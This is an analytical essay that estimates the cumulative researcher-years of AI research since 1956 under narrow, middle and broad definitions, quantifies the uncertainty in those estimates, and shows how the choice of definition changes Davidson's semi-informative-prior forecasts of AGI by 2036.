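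At $100,000 each, 50,000 researchers would cost $5 billion a year. The model instead starts with $10 billion a year of spending on software research, with a range of $2 billion to $50 billion. At the same salary, that range would pay for 20,000 to 500,000 researchers.

*GATE* does not estimate past work, but the r/g shortcut gives a total by dividing its 50,000 researchers by the field's annual growth rate. The total is about 560,000 researcher-years if the field grew at 9% a year, as the number of papers did, and 200,000 if it grew at 25%, close to the rate for company researchers since 2012. The lower figure is less plausible because the field as a whole grew more slowly than its company laboratories.

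### Growth rates without a total

Several recent studies examine whether AI systems that do AI research would speed up progress. The answer depends on how much additional progress comes from additional research, which researchers often estimate by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Multiplying the number of researchers in every year by ten would leave both rates unchanged, so the calculation does not require knowing how many researchers there are.

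Many published estimates measure effort by the number of staff at a few leading companies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates that this number grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a continuous growth rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year, based on OpenAI's staff numbers and Epoch AI's data on several laboratories.

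These rates describe a few companies during a boom. If the whole field had grown 2.4-fold a year to reach 258,000 full-time researchers in 2024, it would have had only one researcher in about 2010. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that employee counts are not researcher counts, and would like companies to publish separate figures for researchers and engineers.

A study's result can depend heavily on which group it counts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth in efficiency at 0.92 a year, or 1.07 units for each unit of growth in research effort. If effort grew only as fast as the number of AI papers, 9% a year, the figure would be more than ten.

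Some studies count authors instead of employees. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, describes a 2020 master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted the people publishing in each branch of machine learning. In computer vision, the number of authors had grown about tenfold, but progress had not sped up. Adding up the branches would not give a reliable total for the field, because someone who published in two would count twice.

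Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also measures research effort by the number of authors in computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error) and two other kinds of software. For each of these four, the only data on progress was an average growth rate over several years. The best data came from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers improve in public. Effort there was measured by the number of tests of proposed changes, which cannot be converted into a number of people without knowing how many tests one person runs.

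Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) likewise uses growth in the number of human researchers to represent effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) gives a much lower rate, under 5% a year, but that rate covers research in every subject.

Some published measures of "research effort" include computing power as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues include both, and weight each input by its share of spending. Suppose a third of research spending goes to salaries and the rest to computing power. If the number of staff doubles every year and computing power grows 3.3-fold, research effort grows about 2.8-fold a year. A reader who took that as the growth in the number of researchers would greatly overestimate it.

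A common measure in economics has a similar problem. As Clancy explains, Bloom and colleagues divided the semiconductor industry's research spending by researchers' wages to find how many researchers the industry could have hired if it had bought nothing else. They called the result the "effective" number of researchers. If salaries are a third of an AI company's research spending, this method gives three times as many researchers as the company has.

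### Where the estimates really disagree

| Source | Who or what counts | Region | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser and Sinick | papers, authors, funding and prizes in AI | worldwide, with some US data | mostly 1990–2013 | comparison with computer science | about 10% of computer science |
| Douglas and Verstyuk | computer systems analysts and computer scientists | United States | 1970–2022 | census data | growth only |
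| niplav | AI researchers, not defined | worldwide | 1956–2025 | growth from an assumed start | 150,000–5.4 million person-years |
| *GATE* | AI researchers, scaled up from authors | worldwide | about 2025 | rough assumption | 50,000 people |
| Clancy, on Besiroglu | authors in computer vision | worldwide | up to 2020 | count of authors | about tenfold growth |
| Cunningham and colleagues | all staff at leading AI companies | mainly United States | 2022–25 | company headcounts | two- to threefold growth a year |

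Most of these differences come from definitions. Staff at the leading companies can triple in a year while the whole field grows by 9%, because those companies employ a small part of the field. The American computing workforce grew more slowly after 2000 than before, but this is weak evidence about AI's growth, because AI's share of computing was rising.

The estimates for 2025 from niplav and Epoch AI are compatible because their ranges overlap. niplav's middle value is 166,000 researchers, and its ranges, taken together, run from about 20,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's middle value is 50,000, and its range for spending implies 20,000 to 500,000 researchers.

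The clearest real disagreement is about the size of the field around 2012. At its middle values, niplav's model gives 9,500 researchers in 2013, while the number of papers published implies at least 31,000 full-time equivalents. The gap would be larger if both figures were headcounts, as niplav's is. niplav's figure could be right only for a much narrower group, such as people working on general methods. For the middle definition, the higher figure is more credible because it is based on about 102,000 papers published that year, whereas niplav's is based on 57 years of assumed growth.

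The estimates also disagree about growth after 2012. niplav's lowest rate is 15% a year, while the number of papers grew by 9% a year. Larger teams and unpublished company research could explain part of the gap, but niplav's middle rate of 27% is higher than even the 24% estimated for company researchers.

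## How large is the uncertainty, and where does it come from?

Under the middle definition, people will have done about 2.9 million researcher-years of AI research between 1956 and the end of 2026. Faulty records and rough conversions could make this figure wrong by a factor of a little over two in either direction, so the true figure is probably between 1.3 million and 6.5 million. The choice of definition matters more, because the narrow definition gives about 0.6 million researcher-years and the broad one about 11.5 million, which is about a 20-fold difference.

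### A reconstruction by period

Each cell gives a low, middle and high value in thousands of researcher-years. An asterisk marks the cells that are mostly guesswork.

| | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–73 | 0.4 / 1.5 / 5.5* | 1 / 3 / 9* | 2 / 6 / 18* |
| 1974–86 | 2.4 / 7.5 / 24* | 10 / 25 / 63 | 20 / 50 / 125* |
| 1987–2011 | 45 / 130 / 380* | 300 / 660 / 1,500 | 530 / 1,300 / 3,200* |
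| 2012–22 | 90 / 260 / 750* | 580 / 1,300 / 2,900 | 1,800 / 4,500 / 11,000* |
| 2023–26 | 62 / 180 / 520* | 400 / 900 / 2,000 | 2,800 / 5,600 / 11,000 |
| Total | 200 / 580 / 1,700 | 1,300 / 2,900 / 6,500 | 5,200 / 11,500 / 25,000 |

From 1987 on, the values for the middle definition are based on counts of AI papers. The series built from Microsoft's database and the AI Index implies about 940,000 papers for 1987–2011 and 1.63 million for 2012–22. It gives another million for 2023–26 if 2025 and 2026 each had as many papers as 2024.

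*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) has the best data for estimating how many people wrote these papers. It identifies who wrote computer science papers on arXiv from 2010 to 2025. The estimate in the last row below also assumes that authors spend 40% of their working time on AI research.

| | 2010–12 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 2.64 | 4.75 |
| Papers per author per year | 1.54 | 2.36 |
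| People per paper | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Researcher-years per paper | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The estimates assume 0.7 researcher-years per paper up to 2011 and 0.8 for later papers. The previous assumption was 1, and lowering it is the main reason the total is 2.9 million instead of 3.6 million. Using 0.7 for papers from 1987 is questionable because teams were smaller then. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) reports that the average AI paper had 2.1 authors in 1990 and 4.2 in 2021. But people usually coauthor more papers each when teams are larger, so the number of distinct people per paper changes much more slowly than team size.

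The figure for 2023–26 also includes 80,000 researcher-years of unpublished company research, about half of all company research in those years according to the middle company series.

Budgets are the main evidence for 1974–86. The US government paid for roughly 10,000 to 12,000 researcher-years up to 1987, and other governments may have paid for as many again. Adding some company research and subtracting the work done before 1974 and in 1987 leaves about 25,000 researcher-years. The 44,000 papers from 1974–86 would give 13,000 researcher-years at 0.3 per paper and 44,000 at 1 per paper.

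For 1956–73 we have only a rough ceiling of 150 full-time researchers in 1965, based on ARPA's spending. If the field grew by 15% a year before and after 1965, it did about 3,200 researcher-years of work over the period. niplav's model, which has an overall range of 150,000 to 5.4 million researcher-years, gives about 2,600 for the same period, but its growth rates are also assumptions. Membership of SIGART, the American AI group, provides a weak check. If its 1,241 members in 1973 spent 40% of their time on AI research, they did the work of about 500 full-time researchers, compared with about 450 for that year in the calculation from ARPA's spending.

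Every narrow figure depends on a guess about what share of research aimed at general methods. The table uses half for 1956–73, 30% for 1974–86 and 20% since then. Stricter counts of papers give some support for the 20%. The 180 journals and conferences in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* published about 497,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021, roughly a fifth of the 2.3 million in the wider series. However, these counts are based on venue, and a paper in a leading venue may still be about a single application.

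The narrow figure for 2023–26 comes to 45,000 full-time researchers a year, close to Epoch AI's rough estimate of 50,000. Another check uses a study that ranked AI experts by their papers and, according to Asia Business Daily, covered around 200,000 researchers and 96,000 papers and conference presentations from 2015 to 2024. If each person did one to three years of full-time research in that decade, the total is 200,000 to 600,000 researcher-years. The table gives 440,000 for the longer period of 2012–26.

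The broad figure for 2023–26 starts from the 519,000 American AI development workers that Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated for March 2026. The United States has about 42% of the AI authors and inventors that Zeki counts outside China, or 28% after multiplying Zeki's total by 1.5 to include China. If the United States also has 28% of AI development workers, there are about 1.8 million worldwide. The table uses a growth rate of 20% a year for this workforce from 2012, which is a guess between the growth rates of papers and of company researchers.

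For 1974–86, the broad figure adds the expert-systems industry's other workers to the researchers. For 1956–73 and 1987–2011, it doubles the middle figure. Doubling seems reasonable for the early years, because support staff outnumbered researchers at MIT's first AI project and some of the support staff were programmers.

### Definition, measurement and conversion

An error of definition comes from including the wrong people, or from comparing totals that include different people. Counts of AI papers published in 2024 show how large it can be:

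| Source | What it counts | AI papers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Science | worldwide | 60,000 |
| Stanford HAI | worldwide, journals and conferences only | 186,000 |
| Stanford HAI | worldwide, including preprints and books | 258,000 |
| Chinese white paper | China alone | 273,900 |

*New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) gives the lowest figure, and Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* gives the highest. Stanford HAI attributes 17.8% of the papers it counts to China, or about 46,000. That would rise to about 75,000 if papers of unknown origin were split among countries in the same proportions as the rest. The white paper counts 3.6 to 6 times as many, probably because it covers AI used in other sciences as well as computer science, and all of these counts could be correct.

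Measurement errors come from faulty or missing records. The number of computer science papers on arXiv rose 12.3-fold from 2010 to 2023, while Li and colleagues found that formal publications in the DBLP catalogue only doubled. Treating arXiv as a record of the whole field would put growth at 21% a year instead of 5.5%. Much of the difference arose because more researchers began posting preprints. Errors in matching names to people seem to be small, since cleaning up the names lowered the number of arXiv authors in 2025 by only 1.4%.

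Converting papers or money into numbers of people introduces errors. Plausible values for authors per paper and papers per author used to allow anything from 1.5 to 4 people per paper, so the new figure of 2.0 makes the headcount much less uncertain. But nobody has measured what share of their time these people spend on AI research. A share between 20% and 60% would mean 0.4 to 1.2 researcher-years per paper.

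AI writing tools may also have reduced the number of people per paper since 2023. One of the studies reviewed in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) estimated that researchers published 36% more on arXiv after adopting these tools. That may be too high, because the study dated adoption from the first paper that a detector flagged, and people who write more papers are more likely to have one flagged.

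When Li and colleagues divided each paper equally among its authors, average output per author was almost the same in 2025 as in 2021, and the increase in the number of authors explained 99% of the growth in papers from 2022 to 2025. People who published in both 2021 and 2025 increased their output by 41%, but about two-thirds of the authors in 2025 had first posted a computer science paper on arXiv after 2021, and these newcomers averaged only a third as much as the continuing authors. If many newcomers work on AI only occasionally, the 40% figure for working time is too high for recent years.

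### How the errors combine

These errors multiply the estimate, so it is easier to work with their logarithms, which add. Suppose the number of papers is right to within a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the conversion to within a factor of two. Their base-10 logarithms are 0.176 and 0.301. If both errors pushed the same way, the result would be wrong by a factor of three. If they are independent, they will often partly cancel, and the usual rule is to square the logarithms, add them and take the square root:

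√(0.176² + 0.301²) = 0.349, and 10^0.349 = 2.2

The table uses this factor of 2.2 for the middle definition from 1987 on. For the middle definition before 1987 and the broad definition in every period, the factors range from 2 to 3 and are mostly judgements. The narrow definition has the uncertainty of the middle one and a further twofold uncertainty about the share of research aimed at general methods. Together these give a factor of 2.9 from 1987 on and between 3 and 4 in earlier periods.

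Because the calculation squares the errors' logarithms before adding them, the largest error contributes most of the total. A perfect count of papers would lower the combined factor only from 2.2 to 2.0, whereas halving the logarithm of the conversion error would lower it to 1.7. A good survey of how AI authors spend their working time would therefore improve the estimate more than another database of papers.

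The totals in the table add the low values together and the high values together, which assumes the errors are the same in every period. If the errors were independent, the range for the middle definition would narrow to about 1.9–5.0 million, but the wider range is safer because the same guess about working time affects every period since 1987.

Averaging more sources does not remove errors of definition. If ten independent estimates are each uncertain by a factor of two, their average is uncertain by a factor of about 1.25. But if including people who only apply existing methods doubles every estimate, it doubles the average too. Averaging sources that use different definitions is no better, because the result does not describe any particular group of people.

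These errors can also change over time. Lu and colleagues assigned each author to the subfield of most of their papers in each year, and found that 54% of about 919,000 changes of subfield were moves into AI. Some of these people presumably moved gradually, but a count based on main field adds each person all at once, so it exaggerates growth during a boom.

### What changes the total

Under the middle definition, 2020 to 2026 accounts for about 1.4 million of the 2.9 million researcher-years, so the total depends heavily on the estimate for those years. If the true figure for that period is twice as high, the total rises by 48%. If the true figure for 1956–73 is ten times as high, the total rises by less than 1%. Doubling the estimate of unpublished company research since 2022 adds only about 3%.

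A forecaster who counts percentage increases faces a different problem. Davidson's preferred trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. The number of such increases between two dates depends only on the ratio of the totals:

number of 1% increases = ln(last total ÷ first total) ÷ ln(1.01)

A tenfold error in either the starting or the final total changes the number of 1% increases by about 231, which is ln(10) ÷ ln(1.01). If the field had done 50 researcher-years of work by the end of 1956, the middle definition gives about 1,100 of these increases by the end of 2026.

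| Change to the estimate | Total | Number of 1% increases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 million | 1,100 |
| 1956–73 ten times as high, including the first year | 2.9 million | 870 |
| 2020–26 twice as high | 4.3 million | 1,140 |
| Every year twice as high | 5.8 million | 1,100 |

The early years are also the least well documented. The Dartmouth workshop amounted to about one researcher-year, and starting from that instead of 50 researcher-years would add about 390 increases. Including 550 researcher-years of work from before 1956 would remove about 250 increases but raise the total by only 0.02%.

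An error that multiplies every year's estimate by the same factor, such as a constant error in the time spent on each paper, does not change the number of increases. Likewise, a definition matters for this count only if it changes the field's measured growth.

### What is known better than the total

The ranking of the periods by average effort is much more certain than the size of the effort in each. Under the middle definition, average effort rose from about 170 researcher-years per year in 1956–73 to 1,900 in 1974–86 and 26,000 in 1987–2011. It then reached 118,000 in 2012–22 and 225,000 in 2023–26. The narrow and broad definitions give the same order. Total effort is harder to rank because 2023–26 is short. That period comes second to 2012–22 under the narrow and middle definitions but first under the broad one.

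Growth rates since about 2000 are also fairly consistent, even where the counts differ greatly. Digital Science's count rose from just under 10,000 papers in 2000 to 60,000 in 2024, or nearly 8% a year. The wider series has more than four times as many papers in 2024 but grew by just under 9% a year. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* covers selected venues, where journal papers increased 18-fold from 1990 to 2021, or about 10% a year, and conference papers increased eightfold, or about 7% a year. Company research has grown much faster, so these rates don't apply to the whole field.

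The share of all work done since 2012 is probably the most useful of these results:

| Definition | Share since 2012 | Range | What the range allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 76% | 61–84% | general-methods share falls from 30% to 15% after 2011, or rises from 15% to 25% |
| Middle | 76% | 68–83% | work since 2012 is 1.5 times lower or higher, with earlier work unchanged |
| Broad | 88% | 79–94% | work since 2012 is two times lower or higher, with earlier work unchanged |

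The share of research done in the last 15 years is least certain under the narrow definition, because nobody knows whether research on general methods grew as fast as the rest of the field. Even if such research fell from 30% to 15% of the total after 2011, about three-fifths of it would still date from those 15 years.

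## How does growth after 2012 change the number of failed attempts at AGI?

The answer depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose the number of AI researchers grew by 11% a year until 2012 and by 27% a year from 2012 to 2025. If each calendar year is one attempt, 19% of the failed attempts came after 2012. If every 1,000 researcher-years is one attempt, 90% did. Davidson chose to define an attempt as a 1% increase in all the effort so far, which makes the share about 22%. On that definition, the growth after 2012 adds only a little to the evidence that AGI is hard to build. It affects forecasts more, because it means more attempts in the coming years.

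### How failures lower the estimate

Davidson treats the history of AI as a series of trials that all have the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Every trial so far has failed, and each failure is a reason to think the chance is lower. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures:

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (N + n)

Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of the longer work, gives an example with calendar years. Someone who started with a 1/100 chance of AGI in 1956 had seen 64 failures by the end of 2020, so their estimate for 2021 was 1/164. That implies a chance of about 9% over the 16 years to the end of 2036. A sceptic who started at 1/1,000 would have moved only to 1/1,064, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries would not be surprised by 64 failures.

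The formula adapts Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. Laplace's rule sets N at 2, which would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* recommends replacing the 50% with a lower figure based on similar cases or common sense.

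Davidson settled on a first-trial probability for AGI of 1/300 per calendar year, within a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 such successes, which took a median of 75 years, and lowered the estimate because the list leaves out failures. At 1/300, the chance of success within 100 years is 25%.

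The full formula has another setting, which controls how much each failure counts. Davidson usually set it to 1. Setting it to 0.5 makes each failure count twice as much.

### Three definitions of a trial

The simplest trial is a calendar year, which ignores the size of the field. A trial can also be a fixed amount of work, such as 1,000 researcher-years. Davidson preferred to define a trial as a 1% increase in cumulative effort. Going from 1,000 to 1,010 researcher-years is one trial, and so is going from 1 million to 1.01 million, although the second takes 1,000 times as much work.

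His main reason is that nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI needs. It could be 1 million researcher-years, 10 million, or 100 million. Someone this uncertain has no reason to expect success at one of these scales much more than at another. If each trial is a 1% increase in total effort, every tenfold increase contains 231 trials, wherever it starts. If each trial is a fixed number of researcher-years, there are ten times as many trials between 10 million and 100 million researcher-years as between 1 million and 10 million.

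Fixed-size trials also give strange forecasts when a field grows exponentially. Davidson found that they concentrate the probability of success in a short period, so that AGI might be far more likely to arrive after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70. Continued failure also eventually stops lowering the forecast. Once failures greatly outnumber N, the formula gives a chance of about 50% that AGI arrives by the time the field has doubled its total effort. A field growing by 27% a year doubles its total about every three years, so even after centuries of failure, the forecast would still be about a 50% chance of AGI in the next three years.

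The 1% definition also follows from a common economic model of research, if one accepts two further assumptions. In the model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant:

yearly improvement in A = δ × L × A^φ

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects later work. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is positive, while new ideas become harder to find as the field advances if it is negative. When φ is below 1, adding up the improvements over time makes the level of technology, A, proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is cumulative effort. If φ is 0.5, for example, A grows with the square of R, so a 1% increase in cumulative effort always improves the technology by 2.01%.

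Davidson therefore has to assume that φ is below 1. If φ were exactly 1, the percentage growth rate of technology would be proportional to the number of researchers. But the number of researchers grew for a long time without speeding up technological progress. This is good evidence against φ being 1 for research in general, though weaker evidence about AI in particular.

The other assumption is that every 1% improvement in the technology has the same chance of producing AGI. Davidson defends this judgement mainly by observing that impressive breakthroughs do not seem to become more common with each further 1%.

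If φ were exactly 1, each researcher-year would improve the technology by the same percentage, and fixed-size trials would be the right choice. The case for 1% trials is therefore a case for diminishing returns, meaning that each extra researcher-year adds less to the chance of success than the one before. (Duplicated work within a year is a separate issue.)

### One history counted three ways

If the field had 50 full-time researchers in 1956 and grew as described at the start, it would have done about 165,000 researcher-years of work by 2012 and 1.7 million by 2025. The 1% trials below start once the field has done its first 50 researcher-years.

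| Trial | 1956–2012 | 2012–25 | Share after 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 56 | 13 | 19% |
| 1,000 researcher-years | 165 | 1,540 | 90% |
| 1% increase in total effort | 814 | 235 | 22% |

The number of fixed-size trials each year depends only on the number of researchers, which in this history rises 22-fold after 2012. The final year alone contains more than twice as many of these trials as all of 1956–2012.

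The number of 1% trials each year depends on how much work researchers do compared with everything done before. After 2012 the yearly work grows quickly, but so does the total. The number of 1% trials per year therefore only about doubles:

| Year ending | 1966 | 1980 | 2012 | 2013 | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% trials | 16.7 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 | 22.6 |

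The rate rises gradually because the work done before 2012 is a large part of the total at first. If growth continued at 27% a year, the rate would level off at 24 trials a year, since the total would then also be growing by 27% a year.

The high rate in the 1960s comes from starting with so little past work. The first ten years contain about 290 of the 1% trials, more than the 13 years after 2012, although researchers did fewer than 900 researcher-years of work in that first decade. Davidson avoids this by assuming that total effort always grew at a constant rate. In this history, that would mean people had done about 480 researcher-years of relevant work by 1956. The years after 2012 would then contain 29% of the 1% trials instead of 22%.

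Davidson also considered a compromise, in which the number of trials in a year depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers that year. Under this assumption, about 28% of the trials in the same history came after 2012. The large share under fixed-size trials comes from assuming no diminishing returns.

Growth of 27% a year is close to niplav's middle assumption, but papers suggest that the field as a whole grew much more slowly. Under the middle definition, total effort rose from about 690,000 researcher-years at the end of 2011 to 2.9 million at the end of 2026. The years since 2012 then contain:

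- 21% of the calendar-year trials;
- 76% of the fixed-size trials;
- 13% of the 1% trials, again starting from 50 researcher-years.

The period since 2012 accounts for a smaller share of the 1% trials than of the calendar years because the total grew by about 10% a year after 2011, compared with an average of 19% a year before then. By this measure, there have been fewer attempts per year since 2012 than before, though the 19% average depends on very uncertain figures for the 1950s.

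### Growth rates and the chance of AGI by 2036

To forecast with 1% trials, Davidson needed a first-trial probability. He set it so that a research field growing at a normal rate would get the same forecast as with calendar years. For the normal rate, he used the 4.3% a year that Bloom and colleagues had found for American research as a whole. A year in which AI's total effort grows by 11% then counts as about two and a half years of normal growth.

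His evidence for AI's actual growth was indirect and pointed to very different rates:

| Evidence | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| AI publications in OECD data, last ten years to 2019 | 3% |
| AI publications in OECD data, 1980–2019 | 9% |
| Peer-reviewed AI papers over 20 years, from the 2019 AI Index | 11.4% |
| From 10 researchers in 1956 to 22,400 in 2019 | 13% |
| From 10 researchers in 1956 to 200,000 in 2017 | 17% |
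| Attendance at the largest AI conferences, 2011–18 | 21% |

Davidson preferred the AI Index figure and rounded it to 11%. The two estimates that start from 10 researchers would fall to about 10% and 15% if they started from the 47 names on McCarthy's list instead.

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 per ordinary year, his results were:

| Growth in total effort | Ordinary years per calendar year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
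|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.7 | 3.2% |
| 4.3% (same as calendar years) | 1 | 4.2% |
| 7% | 1.6 | 6.0% |
| 11% | 2.5 | 7.9% |
| 16% | 3.5 | 9.7% |
| 21% | 4.5 | 11% |

Counting effort instead of calendar years therefore roughly doubled Davidson's central estimate. He also defined trials by the computing power used to train the largest AI systems, which gave 15%. His overall estimate, which combined all three approaches and allowed for the chance that AGI is impossible, was 8%.

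The central estimate depends about as much on the growth rate assumed to be normal as on AI's measured growth rate. Raising the normal rate from 4.3% to 8.6% lowers the estimate from 7.9% to 5.1%. Davidson acknowledged that the ideal figure would be the average growth of the research efforts he had used to choose 1/300. Nobody has calculated that average, but young fields often grow quickly. If those efforts also grew by 11% a year, AI's growth would be normal and the estimate would return to 4.2%.

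These forecasts date from 2021, and Davidson's growth data ended in 2019. Since then, the number of AI papers has grown unevenly, about three times as fast in 2023 as in 2024, and company research probably grew faster than papers in both years. Under the middle definition, total effort rose from about 1.6 million researcher-years at the end of 2020 to 2.9 million at the end of 2026, or about 10% a year. That is close to Davidson's 11%, although this estimate is based on the number of papers staying level after 2024. Under the broad definition, total effort grew by about 18% a year from 2022 to 2026.

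If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the same method gives a lower chance of AGI by 2036. The chance falls from 4.2% to 2.6% when counting calendar years, and is 4.7% if effort grows by 10% a year throughout. Most of the fall occurs because only ten years remain instead of 16.

### Why fast growth works in both directions

Fast growth in the past means that more attempts have failed, which lowers the chance for each new one. Fast growth in the future means more new attempts. The two effects can be separated by changing one growth rate at a time, still with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a forecast made at the end of 2020:

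| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 4.3% growth after 2020 | 11% growth after 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% growth up to 2020 | 4% | 10% |
| 11% growth up to 2020 | 3% | 8% |

Future growth matters more here because the forecaster started out sceptical. Growth of 11% raises the number of past failures from 64 ordinary years to 159, but N + n only from 364 to 459. The same growth raises the number of trials between 2020 and 2036 from 16 to 40, and the chance of success is nearly proportional to that number.

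Past failures matter more to someone who starts with a higher first-trial probability. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, Davidson got a 17% chance of AGI by 2036 whether effort grew by 16% or 21% a year. Constant growth multiplies past and future trials by the same factor, so the 16 years to 2036 always contain a fifth of all the trials between 1956 and 2036. The forecast can therefore exceed 20% only if the growth rate itself rises.

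Failures also lower the estimated chance of AGI more if AGI might be impossible. Davidson tested this by giving impossibility an initial probability of 20%. By 2020, the failures had raised that probability to 23% when attempts were counted in calendar years, and to 28% when they were counted by research effort growing 11% a year. In the second case, allowing for impossibility lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7.9% to 5.7%.

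A boom continues to produce trials even after the workforce stops growing. The hypothetical field that grew by 27% a year would have about 386,000 researchers in 2025. If that number stayed fixed, they would still complete about 119 of the 1% trials in the next ten years, compared with 105 for a field that had grown by 11% a year all along and kept doing so. The fixed workforce would lose this lead in the following decade, completing only about 53 trials, because each further 1% would take longer as total research effort grew.

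### Objections to counting trials

Some critics think it makes no sense to talk about a first trial, since research is continuous and any division into trials is arbitrary. This is a serious problem for Laplace's rule, which gives a 91% chance of AGI in the first ten years of research if a trial is one year, 83% if it is two years, and 99% if it is a month. Davidson first chooses the chance of success over a longer period, such as 10% in 20 years, and then works out the first-trial probability from that. Shorter trials then each get a lower probability, so the forecast hardly changes. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) accepts this solution.

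Another solution is to drop the first trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposed a correction that does not depend on the unit of time. If something has not happened in n years, the chance that it happens in the next m years is m/(m + n). After 70 years without AGI, that gives 12.5% for the next ten years. But after only one year without AGI, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the second year. Most people in 1957 had better reasons than one failed year to expect a longer wait, and a low first-trial probability is a way to include those reasons.

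Even when the length of a trial no longer matters, the first-trial probability still depends on judgement. When trials are measured in calendar years, raising it from 1/3,000 to 1/50 increases the chance of AGI by 2036 from 0.5% to 12%. That range is much wider than the 3.2% to 11% that comes from uncertainty about growth. Epoch AI likewise considers the choice of comparable technologies the most important part of the method. Better data on researcher-years would therefore not remove most of the uncertainty.

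Treating trials as independent attempts with a constant chance of success is also unrealistic, because research builds on earlier research and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades they came within a factor of two of the simple model. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and calendar-year trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% in the simple model, 5.4% if AGI required two achievements, and 6.9% if it required 100. Requiring more achievements raised the chance by 2036 because he kept the probability of success within 100 years the same, so a lower chance early on meant a higher one later.

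This reply works only for someone who does not know how many achievements are still missing. In another of Davidson's examples, which uses Laplace's 50% for each achievement, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one is missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are. This example probably exaggerates the difficulty, because it assumes that success on one achievement doesn't make success on the others more likely.

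People joined the field after 2012 largely because neural networks had started to work, so the field's fast growth is a sign of progress. But the formula counts those years only as additional failures. Davidson acknowledged this weakness, which affects all the definitions based on research effort.

The method deliberately leaves out everything known about what AI systems can do, because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust using other evidence. In 2021 he thought the near-term forecasts were too high, because the AI systems of the time were far from AGI. Evidence from later systems could instead raise the estimate. He also noted that such a starting point is not useful when the excluded evidence is reliable and informative, such as when predicting an iPhone's release date after the company has announced it. Forecasters should give less weight to the number of past failures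 the more they trust direct evidence about current systems.

The start date matters less than it seems. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and calendar-year trials, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC lowers it to 0.2%, but that counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance was about 3%.

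A late start matters more for trials based on effort, because it removes more failures. Starting in 2000 raised Davidson's central estimate for these trials from 8% to 10%, and his high estimate from 15% to 25%. In the history with 27% growth, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 also raises the share of 1% trials that fall after 2012 from 22% to 65%.

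## Is a researcher-year in 2026 the same amount of effort as one in 1960?

A researcher-year is the same amount of human working time in any decade, but it does not produce the same number of attempts. People doing AI research in 2026 probably repeat one another's work more than their predecessors did. They also get billions of times as much computing power for the same money, and AI systems now do part of the job. Repetition reduces the number of distinct attempts per researcher-year, while computing power and AI assistance increase it, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the size of any of these effects.

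### Repeated work

Two people working on the same problem often achieve less than twice as much as one, because they try some of the same things. Economists usually allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1:

effective effort in a year = (number of researchers)^λ

MacAskill uses 0.75 for λ in a model of technological progress. At that value, 100 times as many researchers count as 100^0.75, or about 32 times the effort. Applying the formula to the average number of researchers in each period, under the middle definition, gives:

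| λ | 100 times the researchers count as | Share of all effort since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no duplication) | 100 times the effort | 76% |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 67% |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 55% |
| 0 | the same effort | 21% |

When λ is 0, extra researchers add nothing, so the result is the same as counting calendar years. Researcher-years and calendar years are the two ends of one scale, and a forecaster who finds both too extreme can choose a value in between.

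The adjusted figures are meaningful only for comparing one year with another, because their size depends on the unit the formula is applied to. With λ at 0.75, the total since 1956 falls from 2.9 million researcher-years to about 165,000 if the formula is applied to individuals, or to about 290,000 if it is applied to ten-person groups. The 94% drop in the first case therefore does not mean that the field wasted 94% of its work.

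The correction may not matter much to forecasts either. Davidson compared AI's growth with that of research in general, which presumably involves duplication too, and using the same λ for both leaves Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 unchanged at 7.9%. If duplication affected only AI, a λ of 0.75 would lower the estimate to 6.6%.

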